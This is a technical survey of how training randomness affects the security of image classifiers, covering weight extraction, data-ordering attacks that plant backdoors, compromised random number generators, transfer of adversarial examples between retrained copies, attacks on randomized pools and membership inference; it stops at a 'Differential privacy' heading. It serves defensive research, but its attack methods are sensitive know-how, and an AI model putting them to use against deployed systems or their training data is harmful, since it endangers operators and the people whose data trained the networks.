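Jordan's 60,000 runs give an upper limit on how unpredictable the answers are. If $p$ is the share of runs that classify an image correctly, $p(1-p)$ averaged about 0.021 over the 10,000 test images. For a given average, entropy is highest when $p(1-p)$ is the same for every image, which here gives 0.15 bits per image. The list of test images a network gets right therefore has at most about 1,500 bits of entropy, compared with 708,000 bits for the order of the training images in one epoch.

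An attacker who trains a single copy of ResNet-18 can predict about 95% of the target's answers on CIFAR-10 test images. Most of the wrong predictions are on difficult images, which an attacker who chooses the inputs can avoid.

### What the recipe alone gives

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that an attacker who knows the training process can use it to train one or more surrogates. With the same data, the attacker can train a hundred surrogates from the same distribution of networks as the target and estimate how often the process produces a given answer to any input. Keeping the seed secret does not prevent this. It hides only how the target differs from a typical network, which hinders attacks that need an exact copy more than attacks that work on most copies.

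The attacker doesn't need the training labels. Jagielski and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who had the CIFAR-10 training images without labels and could ask the target network to label some of them. The attacker's network agreed with the target on 88.8% of the test images with 250 labels and 94.0% with 4,000.

### How randomness limits imitation

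According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), an attacker copying a network may want high accuracy on the task, high fidelity (the same answers as the target, including its mistakes) or functional equivalence (the same output for every input). Training randomness does little to prevent high accuracy, but it limits fidelity and functional equivalence.

Jagielski and colleagues measured this limit on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained substitute networks on a target's answers, controlled the seeds for initialization and mini-batches separately, and repeated each condition ten times. The table gives the rates of agreement:

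| Seeds shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (only GPU rounding varied) | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Mini-batches only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Initialization only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

On ordinary test images, sharing both seeds raised agreement by only 0.3 points, because rounding alone made the runs diverge. The gain was 6.5 points on images altered to fool the target and 5.5 points on random noise. Agreement was much lower on those two kinds of input, so agreement on test images understates how much copies can differ on other inputs.

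Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the exact training set cannot exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. That figure is specific to their training recipe, which produced networks that were about 90% accurate, and to hardware whose rounding varied, so it does not limit an attacker who can replay the target's training exactly.

### Recovering the weights without training a copy

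Since 2019, researchers have made the most progress towards exact copies of a target model by calculating its weights from its outputs. The attacker doesn't train a copy, so training randomness offers no protection against this attack.

The attacks use the kinks in a network's output where a neuron switches between blocking its input and passing it on. For example, a network with one neuron might compute $3\max(0,2x-1)$, which is zero up to $x=0.5$ and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who queries both sides can find the kink and the slope, and therefore the whole function. The attacker can't tell whether the two weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, because both pairs give the same outputs if the bias is scaled to match.

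Jagielski and colleagues used this idea on networks with one hidden layer. Later attacks worked on deeper networks and needed less information. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) copies trained networks using only the predicted class. It follows the boundary between two classes and collects the points where the boundary bends because a neuron switches on or off. Bends from the same neuron determine its weights up to a common sign, and comparing the boundary's directions on either side of the bends determines that sign.

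The copies agreed with their targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs, but the targets had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network computes with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would not let the attacker submit arbitrary numbers.

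Convolutional networks are also becoming vulnerable to weight extraction. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), attacks that need only the predicted class now work on some networks that use average pooling, which shrinks a grid by averaging neighbouring values. For networks that use max pooling, which keeps the largest value, existing attacks still need the raw outputs. ResNet-18 is far larger than the networks Ito and colleagues copied, but anyone designing a defence that relies on secret weights cannot assume they will stay secret.

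### What knowing the seed adds

*Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (2023) assumes that attackers usually don't know the seed, because many training scripts set no seed or an unpublished one. Even with a published seed, hardware noise can prevent an attacker from reproducing the training run exactly.

The seed still reveals the starting weights, which can help an attacker even without replaying the training run. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a network learned to classify handwritten digits far better than chance without training on any digits or labels. It had the same starting weights as another network that had been trained on the digit task. It learned only to match that network's extra outputs, which had no role in the task, on images of random noise. The effect required shared starting weights.

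The explanation holds while the two networks are close. Let $\delta$ be the difference between their weights and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs. These outputs differ by about $J\delta$, and a gradient step to reduce that difference changes $\delta$ to $\delta-\eta J^\top J\delta$. Since $\delta^\top J^\top J\delta=\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$ cannot be negative, a small enough step never moves the copy's weights further from the target's. This is not guaranteed for networks that start far apart, because the approximation fails.

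If a model was trained from public pretrained weights, an attacker can learn its starting weights even if the seed is secret. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) reports that copies of a model were much worse when the attacker started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), an attack that reconstructs a training image failed when the attacker didn't know the model's starting weights.

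### Attacks on the data order

An attacker who controls the order of the training data can damage a network without altering any image or label. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues assume malicious code in the storage system, the operating system or the program that picks the mini-batches. The code trains a small surrogate model on the same data and uses the surrogate's losses to choose a harmful order.

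They tested this on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, where normal training reached 90.5% accuracy. Changing only the sequence of mini-batches lowered accuracy to 78–80%. When they instead regrouped the images into new mini-batches according to their loss, the best accuracy was 26–31%, which the networks reached in the first epoch, before the attack began. For nearly all of the remaining epochs, accuracy was little better than guessing.

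Data order may explain little of the 12-point accuracy loss from resequencing. In those runs, the attacker reused the data recorded in the first epoch, and training accuracy above 99% suggests that the network overfitted to it. When the attacker resequenced new mini-batches in every epoch, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.6 to +0.3 points.

Another result suggests that small changes of order do limited damage. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to make neurons stop responding by choosing which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits came first in training. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. They trained only one network per condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

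A fixed order that repeats in every epoch can have much larger effects. *The Order Is The Message* describes networks trained on modular arithmetic with 0.3% of all possible examples. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy, while ordinary shuffling led to 0.3% accuracy and a harmful order prevented learning. The task is small and artificial, but someone who inspected only the examples would have found nothing wrong in any of these runs.

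Data order can even plant a backdoor, so that a hidden pattern in an image makes the network choose the attacker's class. Shumailov and colleagues selected unaltered images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with the pattern. When they had full access to the network, the backdoor worked on up to 91% of test images, compared with over 99% when they altered the training images directly. This attack repeats some images and omits others, so counting how often each image appears could expose it, but would not expose a harmful order that uses every image once.

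### Compromised generators and safeguards

An attacker can also control training through the random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues distinguish attacks on the source of the seed, on libraries that supply random numbers and on the machine-learning framework. Controlling the framework gives an attacker the most power but is easier to notice. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes how a compromised random number generator could reach users of image-generation models through a malicious software package or a tampered system image. It proposes random numbers from quantum hardware as a defence, though these help only if the attacker cannot also change the code that reads them.

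*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) notes that most training programs never check whether a shuffle was random. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their mini-batches came from. For example, a developer can recompute the order from a recorded seed and compare it with the order the network received.

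Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard that finds the functions in PyTorch that use random numbers and replaces insecure calls. If a call has no generator of its own, the tool supplies one with a seed from the operating system. This raised the training time for one epoch of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 15 to 22 seconds. An optional mode that also tests whether the numbers follow the expected distribution raised it to 132 seconds.

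Such tests can detect a faulty generator, but they can't detect that an attacker knows the seed, because the numbers from a known seed such as 42 look as random as those from any other.

### Secret seeds and reproducible results

Researchers publish seeds so that others can repeat their runs, but an attacker can use a published seed to recover the starting weights, the data order and possibly the finished network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defender to keep a small secret but recommends that researchers release their code and the networks they tested.

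A defender can keep a network secret and still let outsiders test its training recipe by publishing the recipe and several networks trained with other seeds. Outsiders could attack these networks freely, but this does not prove that the secret network came from the same recipe.

Proving that requires a record of the actual run. In proof-of-learning, a developer keeps such a record so that a verifier can repeat parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines ways to forge the record and concludes that reordering the data is unlikely to work on its own. The provenance test of Kuditipudi and colleagues also requires the developer to have kept the training order.

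The defender could show the record only to a trusted auditor, or delay its release. To delay it, the defender would publish a hash of the seed before training and the seed itself after retiring the network. Anyone could then check that the seed matches the hash. The seed must be long and random, because an attacker could find a seed such as 42 by hashing likely guesses.

### Hardware noise instead of a secret seed

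A defender might instead publish the seed and leave deterministic settings off. Rounding differences would then make the network differ from any replay of its training. In ResNet-14, these differences caused nearly as much disagreement between runs as changing the seed did.

No one chooses this randomness or knows how much of it there is. Two runs that give different networks show only that at least two outcomes are possible. There may be no variation on a CPU, and a software update can remove it from a GPU operation. An attacker who controls the machine could also turn the randomness off.

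Hardware noise doesn't hide the starting weights either, and it may vary networks' responses to an attack less than changing the seed does. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, networks that differed only in rounding agreed on more of the adversarial images than networks with different seeds did. The noise also stops an honest verifier from repeating the run exactly unless the defender records the rounding, and that record must stay secret.

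A defender could avoid some of these problems by publishing the seed but secretly making slight changes to six randomly chosen starting weights, because training amplifies tiny differences. In ResNet-18, the choice of weights alone provides roughly 130 bits of randomness, far too many to guess. The defender could reveal the choice later to allow an exact replay, but until then an attacker would still know almost all of the starting weights.

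## Retrained copies as a defence against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. If a network $f$ correctly assigns the image $x$ to class $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is small enough that a person would still see the same object. It usually caps the change to any single pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031.

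Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker who has the weights can find an adversarial example by computing the gradient with respect to the pixels instead and changing the image to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in small steps and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds the allowed limit. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) used PGD on ResNet-18 networks that classified about 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It fooled them on about 9,085 of the 10,000 images, nearly all of those they had got right.

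### Three ways to use retrained copies

Without the weights, an attacker cannot compute this gradient directly. A defender could therefore train copies of a network with secret seeds and use them in one of three ways:

- deploy a single copy and keep its weights secret
- replace the deployed copy from time to time
- keep a pool of copies and pick one at random for each query

Security researchers call a system that keeps changing in this way a moving target. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes such a defence for networks that detect falsified measurements in a power grid. The defence replaces the usual single network with a pool of networks and updates the pool periodically, so that what an attacker has learned about the weights goes out of date.

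Other defences add random noise to the input or the weights at each query. The defender chooses the distribution of this noise, which can allow a guarantee. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) proves one for normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel. An attack of Euclidean length $\alpha$ can raise the probability of an error by at most $2\Phi(\alpha/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, the limit is 38 percentage points. Retraining gives no comparable guarantee, because a small change to an image could move every copy from the right answer to a wrong one.

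### Why transfer decides the outcome

An attacker who knows the training recipe can train a surrogate network, make an adversarial example that fools it, and submit that example to the hidden copy. The attack works if the example transfers, or fools the hidden copy too. The transfer rate is the fraction of adversarial examples for one network that also fool another.

Two ResNet-18 runs disagree on 4.8% of ordinary test images, but that rate is little help in predicting whether an adversarial example made for one run will fool the other. Suppose a network multiplies each of an image's 100 pixels by a weight of 1 or −1 and adds the results. A positive total gives the correct answer, and this image's total is 1.5. If an attack can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, it lowers the total most by shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, for a drop of $100\varepsilon$.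 Now suppose a second copy also gives a total of 1.5, but has the same weights as the first at only 80 pixels and opposite weights at the other 20. The same attack lowers its total by $80\varepsilon-20\varepsilon=60\varepsilon$.

| Change per pixel | Total of copy 1 | Total of copy 2 | Copies fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | neither |
| 0.016 | −0.10 | 0.54 | copy 1 |
| 0.031 | −1.60 | −0.36 | both |

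The retrained copies give the same answer for the original image. Whether an attack on one copy also fools the others depends on how much structure they share and how much the attacker changes the image. The copies may share a lot of structure, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar features.

In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, networks with different seeds agreed much less often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Such disagreement does not prove that a defence works, because an attack can fool both networks in different ways. For example, one network might call an altered shirt a coat while the other calls it a dress.

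### Measured transfer between seeds

Ravikumar and colleagues measured the transfer of adversarial examples between ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seeds. Besides PGD, they used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The Carlini-Wagner attack also has a confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the correct class's score.

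| Attack | Euclidean size of the change (SGD networks) | Transfer, SGD networks | Transfer, Adam networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 1.41 | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 25.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% | 3.7% |

As in the toy example, an attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate usually hasn't changed the input enough to fool another copy, while one that uses the whole allowance usually succeeds. The low figure of 25.1% for the Adam networks fits this pattern, since the changes there averaged only 0.27 in size.

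The attacker chooses the method, so only the PGD row matters to a defender. Keeping a retrained ResNet-18 secret would have stopped about one in ten of these attacks. Changing the optimizer as well would not have helped much, because 91.6% of the examples transferred from SGD networks to Adam networks and 95.3% from Adam to SGD.

Transfer between seeds was lower for some other networks. Among VGG-11 networks trained with SGD, 58.6% of the PGD examples transferred without batch normalization and 83.0% with it. A transfer rate measured on one architecture therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

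Training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, known as adversarial training, also reduces the transfer of attacks between networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. Attacks transferred less well between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones.

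*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) also tested retraining on a commercial system, a classifier that Google uses to recognize file types. Attacks succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker had the exact weights, but only 35% of the time when the attacker had a single surrogate network trained with a different seed. This drop is much larger than for ResNet-18, but the seed may not explain all of it, because the surrogates were trained on data from a similar source rather than on identical data. Attacks worked better when the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them, and with enough surrogates they were nearly as effective as attacks on the target itself. Nasr and colleagues concluded that retraining was not enough and developed a different defence, which Google adopted.

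### Random choice from a pool

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) report the most favourable results for retrained copies in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They assume that the attacker knows all the weights of one copy in the pool, but not those of the others, and can change an image only by a limited amount.

Their CIFAR-10 networks were plain convolutional networks with about 84% accuracy. In each of ten repetitions, they altered 1,000 test images to push a known copy towards a chosen wrong class. They then measured accuracy on the altered images, using the Carlini-Wagner attack at four confidence settings:

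| Confidence | Known copy | Known copy with noise added to its weights | Random copy from a pool of 10 | Majority vote of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 87.3% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 78.9% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 72.9% | 79.2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 58.9% | 63.7% |

Separately trained copies were far more robust to adversarial examples than noisy versions of one copy. At confidence 20, the altered images were visibly distorted, yet a randomly chosen copy classified more than half of them correctly.

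The figures for random choice are probably too high, however. With a pool of 10, the attacker's own copy should be picked a tenth of the time, and that copy gets almost everything wrong. Average accuracy should therefore be at most about 76%, which is 90% of the normal 84.6%. The reported 81.6% suggests that none of the ten repetitions picked the attacker's copy. One repetition seems to have picked it with a pool of 20 at confidence 5, where average accuracy was 70.8% with a standard deviation of 23.6 points. Nine repetitions at 78.7% and one at zero would give those figures.

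The attacks were also fairly weak. At confidence 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest change that works, and Ravikumar and colleagues found that such changes hardly transfer even between ResNet-18 networks. Zhou and colleagues also tried PGD with a limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, but the known copy still classified 43.5% of the altered images correctly. A stronger PGD attack fools an undefended network on almost every image. The 71.7% accuracy of a randomly chosen copy in their PGD test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a strong attacker.

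Pools may work better with adversarially trained members. At a PGD limit of 0.08, choosing randomly among ten such networks gave 68.1% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for ordinary copies and 22.5% for a single adversarially trained network whose weights the attacker knew.

Zhou and colleagues anticipate that an attacker could train several networks and attack them together. They reply that the defender can also train several networks and choose at random among different groups of them, which restores the original situation. They tested this by drawing groups of ten from 100 networks. Fooling a whole group required larger changes to the images. A second group resisted these attacks at confidence 0, but much less well at 10 and above. The reply also assumes that groups differ from each other as much as single networks do. But Summers and Dinneen's averages of many networks disagreed with each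 other far less than single networks did, so an attacker probably faces less uncertainty when the groups are large.

### Randomized classifiers as a game

The theoretical argument for choosing a copy at random comes from game theory. Suppose copy A fails only under change $a$, copy B fails only under change $b$, and the attacker can make just one change. If the defender always uses A, the attacker chooses $a$ and always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between A and B, either change succeeds half the time. But if some change $c$ fools both copies, the attacker can choose $c$ and succeed whichever copy is used.

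For a pool of $M$ copies and one image, the general relation is

$$\min_{\delta}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}\;\ge\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_{\delta}\mathbf 1\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}.$$

On the left side, the attacker must use one change to the image against the whole pool, while on the right the attacker can make a separate change for each copy. The difference between the two sides is what the defender gains by choosing a copy at random. For ordinary copies the right side is nearly zero, because PGD fools each one on almost every image, so any protection must come from attacks failing to transfer from one copy to another.

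Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. Their attacker knows the defence but is penalized either for each image altered or for the size of the change. This attacker leaves most images alone and moves the rest only as far as the boundary between classes, or just across it. The defender can relabel the narrow strip where these images land, and the attacker can then adapt to the new boundary. Neither side has a fixed best choice, so the defender benefits from choosing among classifiers at random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that if both sides may randomize, there is always a pair of strategies where neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own.

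The theorem shows that a good mixture exists, but ordinary training may not produce it. In their experiment, Pinot and colleagues built the mixture with a boosting method. It was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack designed for the mixture, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Repeated runs with new seeds do not teach each copy to resist the attacks that fool the others.

### Attacking many copies at once

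An attacker who does not know which copy will answer can look for a change to the input that fools most copies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing every randomized defence this way, and warns that a very large number of possible random outcomes does not make an attack correspondingly harder. An example that fools a moderate number of sampled outcomes often fools new ones too. Against retrained copies, the attacker can collect samples by training surrogate models. If twenty surrogates reveal what nearly all copies have in common, the huge number of possible runs does not prevent the attack.

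The toy network shows why more surrogates help. Suppose each weight of each copy matches a common pattern with probability 0.887, independently of the others. Two copies then match at 80 of the 100 pixels on average, as before. With many surrogates, the attacker can recover the common pattern by taking the majority sign at each pixel. An attack along this pattern lowers a new copy's total by about $77\varepsilon$ on average, compared with $60\varepsilon$ for an attack on one surrogate. The change needed to fool a typical hidden copy falls from 0.025 to 0.019 per pixel, not far above the 0.015 needed with the copy's exact weights.

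This optimization is harder with real networks. Ravikumar and colleagues found that when an attacker targets a group of networks, one network's gradient can dominate, so the attack mostly fools that network. They fixed this by averaging the directions of the gradients, so that a network with a large gradient doesn't count for more.

Attacking the average loss can also miss changes that would succeed, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found this problem in the evaluation of the mixtures that Pinot and colleagues proposed. Suppose two classifiers compute $0.8+\delta_1$ and $0.8+\delta_2$, where a positive result is correct, and the attacker's change can have a Euclidean length of at most 1. Setting $\delta_1=-1$ fools the first classifier, so the attacker can succeed half the time. An attack on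 their average loss instead sets both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to about $-0.71$, which leaves both results positive at about 0.09 and fools neither classifier.

Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed an attack that adjusts the change to the input to fool one member at a time, keeping each adjustment if the pool's average accuracy does not rise. Against this attack, the mixtures lost their advantage on five architectures, including ResNet-18, and did worse than a single adversarially trained network. By the inequality above, a mixture can do worse than that network only if its members are less robust on average, and random choice cannot make up for this weakness if attacks transfer between members.

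This criticism applies to the evidence for the mixtures and does not affect the theorem. It also means that a pool of retrained copies may be unsafe even if it survives an attack on the average loss.

### An attacker who can try again

Choosing a copy at random for each query has a further weakness. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can submit the same input repeatedly until the classifier makes an error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the nag factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomized classifier is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, it is right on all $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. Repetition doesn't help against a fixed classifier, which gives the same answer every time.

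Suppose an adversarial example fools an unseen copy with probability 0.2, independently for each copy. If every query goes to a new copy, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.8^{10}=0.89$. If every query goes to the same hidden copy, the probability stays at 0.2 because repeating the example doesn't help. A pool of ten copies gives intermediate protection, because there is an 11% chance that the example fools none of them, however often it is repeated.

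| Attempts with the same input | New copy for every query | Random copy from a pool of 10 | One hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 20% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 89% | 20% |

Replacing the hidden copy has the same effect more slowly. If an attacker resubmits the example after each replacement, the chance of at least one success across ten independent copies is again 89%. A successful example works only until the defender replaces the current copy, and then it has a 20% chance of working on the new one. At the 90% transfer rate measured for ResNet-18, it would usually work on the new copy too.

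Whether repeated attempts help depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a malicious file past a filter needs only one success, but someone trying to make a camera misread a sign in most of its frames would usually fail with an example that fools a fifth of the copies. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, measure a third goal, the share of different images on which the attacker succeeds. Their rules allow only one submission per original image, so the attacker can't gain from repeated attempts. Within those rules, they found that adding noise to the inputs could stop attackers with limited knowledge but not one who knew the whole defence, although more noise forced that attacker to work harder or make larger changes.

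Lucas and colleagues also tested defences that add noise to inputs, not retrained copies. On CIFAR-10, as the number of attempts rose, the accuracy of a classifier that adds new noise for every query fell below that of one that reuses the same noise. Their argument about repetition relies only on probability, so it applies equally to a random choice among copies.

They also argue that randomness contributes little even against a single attempt, but their evidence is mixed. One of the defences adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with one pattern. Some variation clearly helped, although three patterns were enough to match full randomness. A small pool of retrained networks might likewise provide most of the benefit of a large one,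 but results from adding noise to inputs can't establish that.

A defender can limit the number of attempts or block users who submit suspicious images. The defender can also use a secret function of the image to choose the copy, so that identical images always go to the same copy. An attacker could get around this by slightly changing one pixel, which would usually select another copy and leave the attack almost intact.

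Using one hidden copy does not fully stop a persistent attacker either. Repeating the same input is useless, but the attacker can try different changes to the input or use the copy's answers to improve the attack. Trying ten different changes helps less if the same copies resist all of them. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a way to measure this. The experiment trained 101 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images, and compared how widely the examples from each image transferred.

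### Correlated copies and majority votes

The figure of 89% assumes that copies fail independently, but copies trained on the same data tend to fail on the same examples. Let $\theta$ be the share of copies that a particular example fools. If $\theta$ varies between examples, the probability that ten attempts with a randomly chosen example succeed is

$$1-E\big[(1-\theta)^{10}\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-E[\theta]\big)^{10}.$$

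Suppose half of the examples fool 40% of copies and the other half fool none. The average is still 20%, but the probability that at least one of ten attempts with the same example succeeds is only about 50%. If a fifth of the examples fool every copy and the rest fool none, that probability stays at 20% regardless of the number of attempts.

Correlation between the copies therefore makes repeating an untested attack less effective, but it helps an attacker who first tests examples on many surrogates. That attacker can submit only an example that fools nearly all of the surrogates, and will probably succeed on the first attempt.

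The defender can let the whole pool vote instead of choosing one copy. If 11 copies fail independently, each with probability 0.2, a majority fails 1.2% of the time. If each fails with probability 0.9, a majority fails more than 99.9% of the time. Voting therefore protects only against examples that fool a minority of copies. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that a vote was more accurate than a random copy against attacks that transferred poorly.

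A vote by a fixed pool also gives the same answer every time for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. But the defender has to evaluate 11 networks per query, and the pool resembles the average network more closely than any single copy does. An attacker can imitate that average by training a pool of surrogates.

### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Attack experiments can only show that a particular attack failed. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that no change within the limit $\varepsilon$ alters the network's answer to a given image. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies between runs. They trained ten small four-layer residual networks to recognize handwritten digits and ten more to recognize frost in pictures of the surface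 of Mars. For each network, they tried to prove robustness on 100 test images with a leading verification program, allowing five minutes per image.

| Dataset | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Average certified | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between two halves of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
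| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.9 points (also given as 28.8 in the paper's text), compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. The largest gap between two digit networks was 83 points. Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which kept the accuracies close together and explains part of the difference in spread. But it cannot explain why networks with nearly equal accuracy differed so much in certified robustness.

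With only 100 images, chance alone could produce a spread of about 5 points if the outcomes for different images were independent. Most of the variation on the Mars images is not much larger than that. The variation on the digits is far too large to explain this way, and the networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. Jordan found the opposite for accuracy after long training, where a lucky seed was no better than average on new images.

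Le and Cao warn against choosing the best seed, because its advantage may not carry over to new data and because a gain from luck does not show that a training method is better. None of the 11 papers they surveyed on improving certified robustness reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, so comparisons between methods call for caution. But a defender who only wants one good network does not need to compare methods, and choosing by certified robustness would have worked on the digits. The correlation on the Mars images was too weak to rely on, so the defender would have to check the choice on images not used for the selection.

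The results may not apply to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, since the networks and images were much smaller. The limits on pixel changes were also tiny compared with the changes of 0.2 to 0.4 per pixel that Zhou and colleagues used to attack digits. An image without a proof is not necessarily vulnerable, because the verifier may have run out of time. Some of the spread between networks could therefore reflect how easy each one is to analyze.

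If the variation does extend to other networks, replacing a copy with a randomly drawn one is risky, because the new copy may be much less robust. The defender could train ten copies and keep the most robust. This would reveal little about the seed, since choosing one in ten reduces its randomness by only about 3.3 bits, but each replacement would require ten training runs. Verifying 100 images at up to five minutes each could also take more than eight hours per copy.

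If a defence picks a copy at random from a pool for each query, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually reach every copy, so an image is certain to be safe only if every copy has a proof for it. The 83-point gap between the best and worst of Le and Cao's ten digit networks means that the best had proofs for at least 83 of the 100 images and the worst for at most 17. A pool of all ten could therefore guarantee at most 17 images, while the best copy alone could guarantee at least 83.

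## Training randomness as protection for the training data

A defender may also need to protect the people whose data trained a network. A hospital, for example, might train a network on its patients' records and share the weights with other hospitals. If changing the seed alters the weights more than removing one patient's record does, the variation between seeds might hide whether that patient was in the data.

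### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who has one person's record tries to find out whether it was in a network's training data. If all the training records came from patients with a certain disease, learning that the record was included reveals that person's diagnosis. Researchers usually give each record a 50% chance of being in the training set, so an attacker who guesses at random is right half the time.

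Networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. To exploit this, the attacker trains surrogates with new seeds, some with the record and some without it. From each surrogate the attacker computes a score for the record, such as the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest one. The attacker then computes the same score $s$ from the target network and checks which group of surrogates it fits better. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) makes this decision with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the heights of two bell curves at $s$:

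$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(s;\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(s;\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the record was more likely in the data.

Training randomness makes this attack harder because it widens both score distributions. If the means are 6 and 3 and both standard deviations are 1, the attacker is right 93% of the time. If different seeds double the standard deviations, that falls to 77%.

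Retraining on the same data weakens this protection because each new copy gives the attacker another independent score. In the second case, averaging the scores from four copies raises the attacker's success from 77% back to 93%, and averaging ten raises it to 99%. A defender who regularly replaces a network to stop adversarial examples therefore makes membership inference easier.

Membership inference attacks work much better on networks that overfit. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* reports their success as an AUC, the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random outside example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CIFAR-10 networks that classified all of their 1,000 training images correctly, but only about 30% of the test images, had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92. A network trained on 5,000 images, which classified about 39% of both the training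 and test images correctly, had an AUC of 0.51. These networks were far less accurate than ResNet-18, so the figures do not show how well the attacks would work on ResNet-18. Even when the AUC is near 0.5, an attacker may be able to identify a few unusual records almost every time.

### Differential privacy

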